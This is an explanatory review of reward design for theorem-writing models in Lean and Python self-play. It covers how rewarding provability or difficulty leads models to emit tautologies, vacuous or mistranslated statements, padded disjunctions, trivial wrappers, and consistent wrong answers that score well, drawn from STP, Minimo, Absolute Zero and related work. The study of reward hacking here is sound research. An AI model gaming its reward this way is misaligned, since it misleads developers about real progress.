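# Trivial and degenerate statements when conjecture generators and autoformalizers are rewarded by provability

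## Provers, proof checkers and the models that write the statements

Automated theorem proving is the study of programs that find mathematical proofs. In recent systems a language model, the prover, writes the proof in a formal language strict enough for a much simpler program to check every step. Developers train a prover by giving it many theorems to attempt and rewarding the proofs that pass the check. Some also train, or at least select, a second model that writes the theorems, and this model needs its own reward. If the reward rises with the prover's success, the model can earn it by writing easy, empty or mistranslated statements. If the reward instead favours statements that are only just provable, the model can earn it by making statements needlessly complicated.

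### Statements and proofs in Lean

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. A formal statement in Lean is usually a line or two of code. The statement below comes from the data that *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) used to train a prover, and the last line adds a proof.

```lean
theorem square_bound (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 := by
  nlinarith [hx.1]
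```

The first line introduces a real number x and a hypothesis, `hx`, that x lies between 0 and 1. The second line gives the conclusion. Everything after `:= by` is the proof, here a single tactic, which is a command that calls a routine for building proofs. The tactic `nlinarith` tries to derive an inequality from known ones, and `hx.1` supplies the first half of the hypothesis, 0 ≤ x. This is enough because the right-hand side expands to 1 + 2x + x², so the claim reduces to 2x ≥ 0. Lean accepts the theorem even though the proof never uses the other half, x ≤ 1.

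Tactics can be as elaborate as their programmers like, because nobody has to trust them. Each tactic produces a proof term, which goes to the kernel, a small core program that, according to Lean's reference manual, only checks such terms.

An accepted proof therefore establishes that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, given the definitions and axioms in force. Whether the statement means what its writer intended is a separate question, and Lean's manual tells readers to keep the two apart. The manual's strictest procedure rebuilds a suspect proof in a sandbox and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy, but the trusted copy may still contain human error. No step measures whether the statement is interesting. In ordinary use, a mathematician reads the statement and judges both its meaning and its interest, but almost nobody reads the statements in a training run that produces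 millions of them.

### Why developers generate statements

Formal statements written by humans are scarce. Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library, held just over 250,000 theorems in December 2025, according to *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026), which is little compared with the text that language models train on. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (Wang and Deng, 2020) estimated that a graduate student would need months to master a formal language and then days to formalize each textbook page. Coding agents have since made formalization far more accessible. But Mathlib is reliable because people review it carefully, as *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) points out, and that review is slow. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof trained instead on 80 million machine-translated statements, which Ju and Dong trace back to about one million informal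 problems.

A shortage of statements matters because of how provers learn. The usual method for statements that come without proofs is expert iteration. The prover samples a batch of attempts at each statement, the checker throws out the wrong ones, and the developers train the prover on the rest and start again. The share of attempts at a statement that the checker accepts is the statement's pass rate:

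pass rate = accepted proofs ÷ sampled attempts

Dong and Ma sample 32 attempts per statement, while Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, sample eight. Both numbers give only a coarse estimate of the prover's true success rate. If a prover has a 1% chance of proving a statement on each attempt, the measured pass rate will be zero about 72% of the time with 32 attempts and about 92% of the time with eight.

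Expert iteration trains a prover only on its successful proofs. Once the prover has solved the easier problems in a dataset, nearly all further attempts fail. At one point in a run by Dong and Ma, only about one attempt in 19,000 succeeded. Dong and Ma also consider the dataset itself a limit, because a prover is unlikely to learn college-level techniques from high-school problems however long it trains. A supply of new statements near the prover's current level would, in principle, get around both problems.

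### Conjecturers, autoformalizers and the training loop

An autoformalizer translates existing problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements. For *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions and used their model to translate them into Lean. They trained the model to do this on examples made in the opposite direction, by having GPT-4 translate Mathlib's formal statements into English. Many autoformalizers get their training data this way because language models are considerably better at translating from formal to ordinary language.

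A conjecturer writes new statements rather than formalizing a source text. STP's conjecturer takes a theorem with a known proof and one lemma from that proof, and generates a related statement. From the inequality above, it produced the claim that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1 and the same range of x. The new claim is harder but can be proved with the same idea of expanding the power.

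Only an autoformalizer can misrepresent a source, because a conjecture generator doesn't start from one. But an autoformalizer also benefits from some human judgement, since someone thought each informal problem worth setting. A conjecture generator has to learn what is worth proving from its training data and its reward.

Both kinds of writer fit into the same loop:

1. The writer produces a batch of formal statements.
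2. The prover samples a fixed number of attempts at each one.
3. Lean checks every attempt, which yields a set of accepted proofs and a pass rate for each statement.
4. The developers train the prover on accepted proofs. Many leave out the easiest; Dong and Ma keep a proof only if its statement has a pass rate below one half.
5. The developers use the pass rate, sometimes with other scores, to filter the statements or to train the writer to produce more like the best of them.

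STP's main run in Lean lasted 48 rounds and generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. Xin and colleagues rely mainly on filtering. They discard statements that fail a quality check, look for proofs of the rest, and retrain the model on the results. They repeat this until the model stops improving.

In one form of self-play, one model sets problems, another solves them, and both learn from the outcome. A single model can also play both roles, as in STP. The term comes from game-playing programs, where one side's win is the other's loss. Chen and Li (2026) stress in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that provers and conjecturers have different jobs and are meant to cooperate, with the conjecturer supplying a curriculum from which the prover can learn.

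Whether it does so depends on step 5. In step 4, the checker separates correct proofs from incorrect ones, as Lean's designers intended. Step 5 uses the same verdict to grade the statement, although the checker doesn't measure a statement's worth.

### Four defects

A trivial statement is true, but its proof is so short or so automatic that the prover learns nothing from it. Lean's manual has a clear specimen among its examples:

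```lean
example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

Some statements are trivial because the tactic `decide` can compute the answer. For others, triviality depends on the prover, and a statement that is useful practice in the first round may waste computation by the tenth. Xin and colleagues found many of their autoformalized statements too simple. They had the model sort statements into five grades of quality and dropped the bottom two.

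A vacuous statement holds only because its hypotheses contradict each other or because its conclusion demands nothing. The autoformalizer of Xin and colleagues produced this one:

```lean
example (θ : ℝ) (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z^2 = -1 ∧ z^3 = -1 ∧ z^6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) : θ = 5 * Real.pi / 3
```

Under hypothesis h₀, every complex number squares to −1, which is false for z = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the statement has a one-line proof even though its conclusion is incompatible with h₁ (the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3, not 2√3). The other kind, an empty conclusion, tends to arise when a problem asks for a value. For example, "Find f(3)" might become `∃ y, y = f 3`, which is true of every function.

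Vacuous statements can be hard to detect. Mei and Douglas describe a Lean formalization of a formula from a standard reference work on mathematical functions that passed a faithfulness check. In this check, one model translated the Lean code back into English and another compared the translation with the source. Only a later review of the proof revealed that two of the formal statement's hypotheses, about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, could not both hold.

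An unfaithful statement does not say what its informal source says. Suppose the source reads "the square of an odd integer leaves remainder 1 on division by 8", and the translation is

```lean
example (n : ℤ) (h : n % 2 = 1) : n^2 % 4 = 1
```

This is a true theorem, but an easier one than the source's. Mei and Douglas note that changing a domain, an index or a sign can also leave a statement provable. Other mistranslations can be detected because they are impossible to prove. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports a problem about four primes below 100 whose translation said their sum was 190, although its other premises implied that it was 17. The prover found the contradiction and proved the statement's negation.

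Faithfulness and provability are separate properties. Dong and Ma examined by hand 20 statements from their dataset that the prover had failed to prove. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven were provable. Some of the others were unprovable because the informal problem itself had left out an assumption. The sample is small and includes only unproved statements, so it is weak evidence about the dataset as a whole. A prover can still benefit from unfaithful statements, since it can learn from any correct proof, and Xin and colleagues keep proofs that refute bad translations. But a mistranslation harms the autoformalizer if its reward counts it as a success, and it misleads anyone who later takes the formal theorem for the original.

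Finally, an artificially complex statement is hard because of its length, redundant premises or piled-up clauses, and not because of its mathematics. The inequality from the beginning can be dressed up like this:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) (hy : y^2 ≤ 4 ∧ x * y ≤ 2) :
    (1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 ∧ y ≤ 2) ∨ x + y > 7 ∨ x^3 * y = 11
```

The premise x · y ≤ 2 follows from the others, and the last two alternatives can never hold. The statement therefore reduces to the old inequality and the fact that y is at most 2 if its square is at most 4. A prover may still fail often, for instance by trying to prove one of the impossible alternatives, and the low pass rate then makes the statement look difficult. Bailey and colleagues observed conjecturers drifting towards long chains of "or" in extended runs. Chen and Li point to a similar tendency in Minimo, a 2024 system that learned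 mathematics from axioms alone and produced longer conjectures over time, but not deeper ones.

### Early versions of the idea

Models that set tasks for other models appeared first in navigation and control. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) splits one agent into two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in an environment, for example by moving through a maze and flipping a light switch, and Bob must then undo or repeat what Alice did. Bob's reward falls with t_B, the time Bob takes. Alice's reward is proportional to max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is the time Alice spent, so Alice does best by setting the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet complete. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to propose target positions for simulated robots, and counts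 a target as suitable if the robot currently reaches it between 10% and 90% of the time. Both rules are early versions of the difficulty targets in later theorem-proving systems. Setting tasks was easier in these environments, because a position in a maze cannot be vacuous or mistranslated the way a formal statement can.

*Designing Game of Theorems* (Nagashima, 2019) compares theorem proving with Go. Both have exact rules, but theorem proving is not by default a two-player game. Two provers could race each other on known theorems, but Nagashima expected progress to stall if the real target was something like Goldbach's conjecture, far beyond anything in the training set. Nagashima therefore proposed taking intermediate problems from the search itself. Two variants of a prover each attack the target and collect the subgoals they prove along the way, with an estimate of each subgoal's value.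 They then swap collections, and the variant that proves more of the other's subgoals, weighted by value, wins and becomes the parent of the next pair. The paper presents this as an early design and reports no experiments.

A year later Wang and Deng had a working generator, MetaGen, for Metamath, a formal language with a single inference rule. MetaGen reasons forward from existing theorems, so every new theorem comes with a proof. Wang and Deng trained it to resemble human mathematics rather than to beat the prover, either by having it imitate human proofs or by rewarding it for theorems similar to human ones. Two of the four defects still appeared. To prevent theorems with false hypotheses, which they called "meaningless", they restricted the hypotheses MetaGen could introduce to expressions from existing proofs. They also removed trivial proof steps from part of the prover's training data.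 A prover trained only on human proofs proved 557 of 2,720 test theorems. Adding ten million synthetic theorems raised this to 574 with the trivial steps included and 600 with them removed.

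## Why rewarding provability favours easy statements

Provability is convenient to measure because the prover has to attempt the statements anyway. A statement with an accepted proof is also at least well formed and true. As long as nobody trains on it, the number of proved statements is some evidence of how good the model that wrote them is. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) had two autoformalizers translate the same 10,000 informal problems and gave both sets to one prover, which proved 4,940 statements from the paper's own model and 4,549 from the other. A garbled translation is often impossible to prove, so the higher count is evidence for the new model, but only weak evidence, because easier translations would raise the count too. Once developers reward the count, a model can increase its reward by writing easier statements.

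### A reward equal to the pass rate

Let p(x) be the probability that a single attempt by the current prover succeeds on the statement x. The pass rate s estimates p(x) from a handful of attempts. If a statement writer produces x with probability π(x) and receives s as its reward, its expected reward is

J(π) = Σ π(x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over all statements. An average of probabilities cannot exceed 1, and this one reaches 1 only if the writer puts all its probability on statements that the prover never fails to prove. Any tautology within the prover's reach qualifies:

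```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n = n := rfl
```

Once a writer has found a statement that the prover always proves, it can repeat that statement indefinitely for full reward. If it instead writes a lemma that the prover gets right in three attempts out of eight, it loses 5/8 of a point on average. To maximize its reward, the writer must therefore avoid every statement on which the prover could still improve its success rate. Vacuous and unfaithful statements can also earn full reward, since Lean accepts their proofs like any others.

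The prover gains little from such statements. Many reinforcement learning methods judge each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. *Evolve on Graph* (2026), a paper on answering questions from knowledge graphs, measures a question's learning signal by the average size of its advantages. It proves that this signal is zero when all attempts score the same and greatest when half succeed and half fail. For pass-or-fail scores, the signal is 2√(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of attempts that succeed. A reward of s is therefore highest at s = 1, where the signal is zero. Expert iteration trains directly on accepted proofs, without this comparison, but the prover still learns little from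 a proof it already writes nearly every time.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines this kind of mismatch in general terms. Two rewards form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. Here a policy is a way of writing statements, one reward is the pass rate, and the other is whatever the prover gains from training. The pair is hackable because switching from the lemma to n = n raises the pass rate and lowers the prover's gain.

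Skalse and colleagues also prove that, if all randomized policies are allowed, a pair of rewards falls outside the definition only when both rank the policies identically or one of them is constant. Any other formula based on the pass rate is therefore unlikely to fall outside it, unless the formula ranks policies exactly as their training value does. But the theorem shows only that some change in policy would raise one reward while lowering the other. Whether training finds that change depends on how easily the writer comes across it, and tautologies are among the easiest things for a language model to write.

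### Keeping only the proved statements

A weaker form of the same effect appears when developers give the writer no score at all. They simply keep the statements that the prover managed to prove at least once, and train the writer on those. With k attempts, a statement survives with probability

a(x) = 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ

If an idealised writer learns to reproduce the surviving statements in exactly the proportions in which they survived, and the prover stays the same, each round multiplies the weight of x by a(x). With eight attempts, a tautology keeps its full weight. A lemma with p = 3/8 keeps 98% per round and has 79% left after ten rounds. A statement with p = 1/8 keeps 66% per round and has 1.5% left after ten. At p = 1/100, 8% remains after a single round. If the writer instead copied statements in proportion to their pass rates, the lemma's weight relative to the tautology would fall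 to about one in 18,000 after ten rounds.

Filtering by provability hardly distinguishes among statements that the prover regularly proves, but it removes many of those at the edge of the prover's ability, where much of the new learning would have to come from. In practice, the prover improves between rounds, which slows the loss of these harder statements, and the model that writes the statements also generalises from the ones it has kept.

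The prover's own training data can favour easy statements even more. If every accepted proof becomes a training example, a statement that the prover solves in all eight attempts supplies eight times as many examples as one it solves only once. Dong and Ma correct for this by weighting each proof inversely to the number of accepted proofs of its statement.

Selection of this kind doesn't require training. In the loop described in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), a language model makes up to 16 tries at proving each conjecture and may use the theorems already in its context as lemmas. It sees Lean's error message after each failure and can stop early if it judges the conjecture unprovable. A difficult conjecture can therefore drop out because the model runs out of tries or stops early. The paper calls for work on deeper statements.

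### Five statements under three rules

The numbers in this example are invented. A prover makes eight attempts at each of five statements, and s is the fraction of attempts at a statement that produce an accepted proof. Three rules score the results. The first gives a reward of s. The second gives a reward of 1 − s if the statement has at least one accepted proof. The third accepts a statement only if s is above 0 and at most 1/4.

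| Statement | Accepted proofs | Reward s | Reward 1 − s, if s > 0 | Accept if 0 < s ≤ 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tautology | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Restated library lemma | 7 of 8 | 7/8 | 1/8 | no |
| Useful new lemma | 3 of 8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | no |
| Long disjunction | 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | yes |
| False statement | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | no |

The useful lemma does not rank first under any of these rewards. A reward of s ranks the tautology first, with the restated library lemma close behind. A reward of 1 − s reverses the order of the provable statements, and the long disjunction comes first because the prover so often fails to find its proof. Only the disjunction passes the cut-off.

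Rules very similar to these are in use. *CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on self-play in coding and in Lean, describes 1 − s as a common difficulty reward for tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. Bailey and colleagues also use it, but give no reward to statements whose pass rates are in the top 30% of the batch. The restated library lemma would get no reward if it fell in that group, but the disjunction would still get the highest reward, which is consistent with the drift they observed.

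The cut-off of 1/4 comes from Dong and Ma, although they estimate s from 32 attempts. Their system would still add the lemma's three proofs to the prover's training data, because the lemma's pass rate is below their limit of one half. However, it would not give the conjecturer the lemma as an example to imitate.

With only eight attempts, chance also makes the cut-off less sharp. Suppose each attempt has a 3/8 probability of success for the lemma and 1/8 for the disjunction. A statement passes if it has one or two accepted proofs, so the lemma would pass about 35% of the time and the disjunction about 59%.

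An obvious fix is to favour middling pass rates. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested the reward 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, where s is the pass rate, so statements with a pass rate of 0 or 1 earn nothing. In the example, this reward gives the lemma 3/4, the library lemma and the disjunction 1/4 each, and the rest nothing. In their modified version of an existing self-play system, this reward lowered final validation accuracy by 2%. An earlier system, R-Zero, had used the same reward successfully, and they attribute that success to its other components.

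Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) had better results in *OpenSIR* with a similar score, which peaks in the middle of a chosen range. They train a model on informal mathematics problems that it writes itself, and their instruction-tuned models gained an average of 3.6 points across seven mathematics benchmarks. But they combined the score with rewards for diversity and for long solutions, so the gain can't be attributed to the mid-range target alone. They also found that the solvability score kept the model from moving toward harder problems that were increasingly invalid. A reward that ignored provability would have that problem, and it could not exclude the false statement in the example.

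Another option is to give equal credit to every task whose solve rate falls within a set range. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) counts a task as useful if the model solves it in one, two or three of eight attempts. The lemma and the disjunction would both qualify and receive the same credit.

The lemma wins under a middling target only because of the numbers in the table. If the lemma had one accepted proof and the disjunction three, the same rule would pick the disjunction. No function of s, whatever its shape, can separate two statements with the same s. *CompassPlay* makes this argument and offers some evidence that the difference between such statements matters. It replaces 1 − s with an estimate of how far training on a task would help with a set of reference problems. In coding self-play, over three runs of each method, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

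### Minimo and the collapse to easy conjectures

Minimo provides experimental evidence of a collapse to easy statements (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*). The system learns mathematics from axioms alone, starting with a small language model that has random weights and has seen no human theorems or proofs. The same model makes conjectures and tries to prove them in three separate domains: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. The axioms are written in a small dependent type theory, a formal language in the same family as Lean's.

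A model with random weights would ordinarily write gibberish, so Minimo constrains what the model can write next. At each point, a conventional program works out which continuations can still lead to a well-formed statement, and the model chooses only among those. In group theory, for instance, once the model has written "e =", where e is the identity element, it has to continue with an expression for a group element. Every conjecture is therefore grammatical and uses expressions of the right type, but it can still be false.

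Minimo tries to prove conjectures with a tree search in which the model proposes steps and estimates which branches are worth pursuing. In the early rounds, the search proved only 10 to 20% of the conjectures.

When the search does find a proof, Minimo measures its difficulty by its log-likelihood. If the proof consists of steps a₁ to aₙ, and the model gave step aᵢ the probability q(aᵢ) at the point where it was needed, then

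log-likelihood = log q(a₁) + log q(a₂) + … + log q(aₙ)

A low value means the model assigned the proof a low probability, so the proof was hard to find. The measure is finer than a pass rate because it can show a difference in difficulty between two statements that the search proves every time.

Minimo labels the 10% of conjectures with the least likely proofs "hard", the 50% with the most likely proofs "trivial", and the rest "easy". The model trains on the labelled conjectures, and in the next round it has to generate conjectures under the label "hard". Because the labels are relative to the current batch, the standard for "hard" rises as the model improves. Each run has five rounds of 200 conjectures.

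This design targets conjectures that are both provable and hard, so it does not reward provability alone. But in an early round, 200 conjectures yield only 20 to 40 proofs, and only a tenth of the proved conjectures count as hard, which leaves two to four examples. Poesia and colleagues get more training examples from each round with hindsight relabelling, a technique from reinforcement learning. If a robot misses its target, the attempt still shows how to reach the place where it ended up. Similarly, a failed proof search has usually established other facts along the way, and each of them can become a new training goal with a known proof.

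Suppose the search tries to prove x · y = y · x for arbitrary elements of a group. It must fail, because not all groups are commutative, but it may derive (x · e) · y = x · y along the way. Relabelling turns this fact into a conjecture with a proof, which Minimo can use to learn both conjecturing and proving.

Without relabelling, the agent collapsed to easy conjectures. Some of them amounted to 0 = 0 with assumptions in front that the proof did not need. In Lean, a statement of this kind would look like this:

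```lean
example (a b : ℕ) (h : a = b + 1) : 0 = 0 := rfl
```

This happened even though the model was generating under the label "hard" throughout. The selection effect described above is a likely explanation. Only conjectures with proofs can receive a difficulty label, and the labels are relative, so if nearly all of those conjectures are trivial, the hardest tenth is trivial too. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a shortage of proofs affects a conjecturer, and only indirectly about a reward of s.

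Dong and Ma doubt that relabelling can improve a prover much. They argue that the statements extracted from failed searches are most likely easier than the dataset statements the prover was attempting, so the dataset's difficulty still limits the final result. Minimo has no dataset, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly. But relabelling can only produce facts that the search has already reached, so something else must push a conjecturer trained on them to go further.

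### Harder by growing longer

With relabelling, Minimo improved in all three domains at both generating true, challenging conjectures and proving them. Its later conjectures were harder than its early ones, but mainly because they were longer. In group theory, its conjectures went from e = e to a nested identity whose proof took nine steps.

The difficulty measure may have encouraged this. Every step of a proof adds a negative term to the log-likelihood, so a long proof can count as hard even if each step is nearly obvious. For example, nine steps with a probability of 80% each give a log-likelihood of about −2.0. A single step with a probability of 20% gives about −1.6, so it ranks as easier, even though the model would usually miss it.

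Mathematicians seem to have different preferences. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) examined which theorems in Mathlib people had singled out by listing them among a file's main results, linking to them from lists of notable theorems or giving them names. These theorems tend to have proofs that are long relative to their statements and that draw on several areas of mathematics. When a main result is compared with another theorem from the same subfield, the ratio of proof length to statement length alone ranks the main result higher in about 69% of cases. A combination of features available as soon as the proof exists does so in 78%. Lengthening a conjecture does not in itself raise the ratio, which is high only when the proof is long relative to the statement.

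According to a theoretical result by Chen and Li, the number of theorems a system can prove is also a poor measure of progress. They model all theorems as points in a network and connect two theorems if every prover of the kind they study has nearly the same chance of proving either. Their simplest conjecturer moves at random from a theorem to one of its neighbours, without any reward or judgement about what is worth proving. They show that the number of provable theorems still grows exponentially with the number of rounds if the network is well enough connected and the prover generalises reliably from its training data. But these theorems may be closely related, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic problems.

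### Limits of the evidence

Minimo is a small system, and its results may not carry over to large provers. A run produces 1,000 conjectures, compared with 3.6 million in STP's main run. Minimo chooses each proof step from a finite list, whereas a Lean prover can generate any text. Minimo's model also starts with no knowledge of mathematics. A pretrained model has already seen many sensible statements it can draw on, which might delay a collapse, though it has also seen many tautologies.

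A conjecturer has more time to drift in a longer run, and Minimo ran for only five rounds. Dong and Ma trained for about ten times as many, and write that they therefore had to design the conjecturer's reward carefully to keep the conjectures diverse and relevant.

Later work has extended Minimo more than it has tested the collapse. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* keeps Minimo's loop and three domains and adds a test of usefulness. A theorem counts as useful if later proofs reuse it and its presence makes other proofs more likely to succeed. The resulting model generates many theorems that meet this standard and that a language model also rates as useful. The test addresses the complaint about length, since a long, pointless identity is unlikely to help prove anything else.

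No published experiment appears to have rewarded a conjecturer by pass rate alone and tracked what it wrote. Developers have little reason to run one because the outcome is easy to predict. One of the closest controlled studies is *Survive or Collapse* by Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), although it concerns Python programs and rewards the task writer with 1 − s in every run. A single model writes short programs and also predicts their output. Pu and colleagues varied how they rewarded the predictions and whether a filter admitted only programs that ran and produced the same output twice. Accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter, whichever reward they used, and fell below 1% in every run without it.

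One of their rewards for predictions, like a provability reward, can be earned without doing the intended task. It scores each answer by how many of the model's 16 answers to the same question agree with it, so the model can earn full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. When the filter was off, the model learned to do this within about 200 training steps. Its answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong.

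Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always have a single, definite output. Without the filter, models rewarded for agreement still got worse. Those rewarded for matching the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, at 50% and 58%. Lean is closer to this artificial language than to Python, because its checker gives a definite result for every proof. That should protect a prover from learning false proofs, but the checker will still accept proofs of trivial statements such as n = n whenever the conjecturer proposes them.

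## Difficulty targets: rewarding statements that are barely provable

Under a difficulty target, a conjecturer gets no reward for statements that the prover always proves, so it no longer gains from proposing n = n. It also gets no reward for statements that the prover never proves, because many of them are false. Developers have to choose which pass rates between these limits to reward most. STP, which Dong and Ma built for Lean and for Isabelle, an older proof checker, favours low ones.

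### How STP makes and selects conjectures

STP uses LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 formal statements translated from informal problems. Its seeds are the LeanWorkbook statements that the prover has already proved. The checker reports which lemmas each proof used, and the conjecturer's prompt contains a seed, its proof, and one of those lemmas.

The conjecturer first learns this task from Mathlib. Dong and Ma look for lemmas that are followed in the same file by two theorems whose proofs both use the lemma. The model is given the lemma and the first theorem, labelled "easy", and learns to write the second, labelled "hard".

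A few lemmas, such as the fact that squares are never negative, appear very often, so STP allows each lemma in at most a tenth of the prompts. For about half of the seed proofs, it also adds a prompt that uses the statement `True` as a placeholder lemma, which lets the conjecturer vary the seed in any way.

In each round, STP keeps at most as many conjectures as there are unproved statements left in the collection. The prover makes 32 attempts at every conjecture and every unproved statement, so it spends no more than half its effort on conjectures. A conjecture becomes a training example for the conjecturer if it passes three tests:

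1. Its pass rate is above 0 and at most 1/4, which means that Lean accepts between one and eight of the 32 proofs.
2. An accepted proof uses the lemma from the prompt.
3. It survives an "elegancy filter", which compares the length of its proof with the length of the statement.

Without the second test, a conjecturer could ignore its prompt and write similar hard statements for every seed. STP then reweights the remaining conjectures to keep their topics diverse, but it does not favor lower pass rates within the window. The prover also trains on proofs of conjectures with pass rates up to one half.

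Dong and Ma print a few conjectures from the last round of their Lean run. Here is one of them below its seed, with the names changed:

```lean
theorem seed (n k : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    n - 1 ∣ n^k - 1

theorem generated (x n : ℕ) (hn : 1 < n) :
    (x^n - 1) % (x - 1) ≤ 1
```

The seed statement is that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. The conjecture is that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. For x ≥ 2, this is weaker than the seed, which already implies that the remainder is 0. The conjecture also covers x = 0 and x = 1, where Lean's conventions for subtraction and division by zero again give 0. Dong and Ma call the conjecture unusual and note that its bound is not tight, but they suggest it may help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

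A prover could easily fail on a statement like this because its form is unfamiliar. The pass rate measures how hard a statement is for the current prover, and a weaker theorem in an odd form can be harder for it than a stronger one in a familiar form.

### What the elegancy filter catches and misses

Dong and Ma added the third test to discourage conjectures that are hard only because their goals are complicated. For each conjecture c that has passed the first two tests, STP computes

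E(c) = length of the shortest accepted proof ÷ length of the statement

and drops the 20% of conjectures with the lowest values. A low value means a long statement with a short proof, which suggests that much of the statement is padding. Gangloff's study of Mathlib gives the idea some support, since the theorems that people single out there tend to have long proofs relative to their statements.

Whether the ratio detects padding depends on where the padding is. The table gives the ratio for versions of the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² from the first section, counting characters without spaces or theorem names. The second version adds the unneeded premises y² ≤ 4 and x · y ≤ 2. The third keeps those premises and also pads the conclusion, as in the first section, with the extra claim y ≤ 2 and two alternatives that can never hold.

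| Version | Statement length | Proof length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inequality | 31 | 15 | 0.48 |
| With unneeded premises | 48 | 15 | 0.31 |
| With unneeded premises and a padded conclusion | 69 | 39 | 0.57 |

The unneeded premises lengthen the statement but leave the proof `nlinarith [hx.1]` unchanged, so the ratio falls. The padded conclusion also lengthens the proof, because the prover has to choose the right alternative and then prove two claims, as in `left; constructor <;> nlinarith [hx.1, hy.1]`. This gives it a higher ratio than the original inequality, so the filter would discard the original first. A complicated goal can therefore escape the filter if each added piece requires its own proof step.

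The numerator is also unreliable, since the shortest proof found may not be the shortest possible. A conjecture at the bottom of the window has only one accepted proof, so any detours in that proof raise the ratio. STP partly offsets this by giving shorter proofs more weight in the prover's training. The filter can also remove good statements, such as a long one that follows from a single neat idea, and it removes a fifth of each batch regardless of quality. Chen and Li describe the filter as a heuristic, which seems right, and Dong and Ma report no run without it.

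### Results in Lean and Isabelle

STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook by the end of its Lean run. The best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%, but it came from a different prover, so this is not a controlled comparison. Dong and Ma also continued two versions of ordinary expert iteration from their own starting model, and STP proved more statements than either for the same number of generated proofs.

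A perfect prover would not reach 100%, because many of the translated statements are false. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved statements by hand and estimate that the highest possible score is between 38.7% and 68.5%. By that estimate, STP had proved between two fifths and three quarters of the provable statements.

The Isabelle run shows more clearly why the conjectures helped. At one checkpoint, the prover made 2.5 million attempts at about 79,000 unproved statements, and 131 succeeded, which is the success rate of one in 19,000 mentioned earlier. Those 131 proofs cover at most 0.17% of the statements, whereas the prover proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures. The conjectures therefore gave the prover far more new proofs to train on.

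After self-play, Dong and Ma retrained their Lean prover from the original base model on the proofs it had collected. With 128 attempts per problem, including the proofs of conjectures raised its score from 58.3% to 61.2% on miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school problems, and from 17.4% to 19.5% on ProofNet, which has undergraduate problems. These gains probably understate the value of the conjectures, because the version trained without conjecture proofs still used dataset proofs that the prover had found with the conjectures' help.

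With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model scored 65.0% on miniF2F and 23.9% on ProofNet, and solved 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. In early 2025, these were the best results for provers that write a whole proof at once, but they are weak evidence of what provers can do now.

### Difficulty targets for code and informal mathematics

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a difficulty target to Python tasks. A model writes a short program and an input, and running the program gives the output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. It attempts each task eight times. The reward for writing the task is the difficulty reward described earlier, which is 1 − s, where s is the pass rate, or 0 if every attempt fails.

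Trained without outside problems, the best-performing 7-billion-parameter version rose from 40.2% to 50.4% on a combined average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. Python has much the same role here as Lean, because running a program gives the correct output regardless of the model's prediction, so s measures real successes. A filter rejects programs that crash, import forbidden modules or give different outputs on two runs.

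Even so, the pass rate didn't prevent empty variations. In an experiment that they left out of the final design, Zhao and colleagues required some new programs to build on earlier ones, hoping that difficulty would accumulate. Given an earlier program g, the model often wrote a new program that just returned g(x). This wrapper is exactly as hard as g, so if the model still fails on g half the time, a reward based on the pass rate rewards the wrapper as if it were a new task of the same difficulty.

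*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses informal mathematics questions, which have no checker. One copy of a model writes the questions and another answers them. The answerer responds to each question ten times, and the most common response becomes the official answer. Its share of the ten responses, p̂, stands in for the pass rate. The writer's reward is the mid-range score from the previous section, 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|, minus a penalty for repetition. The answerer trains only on questions for which three to seven of the ten responses match the official answer.

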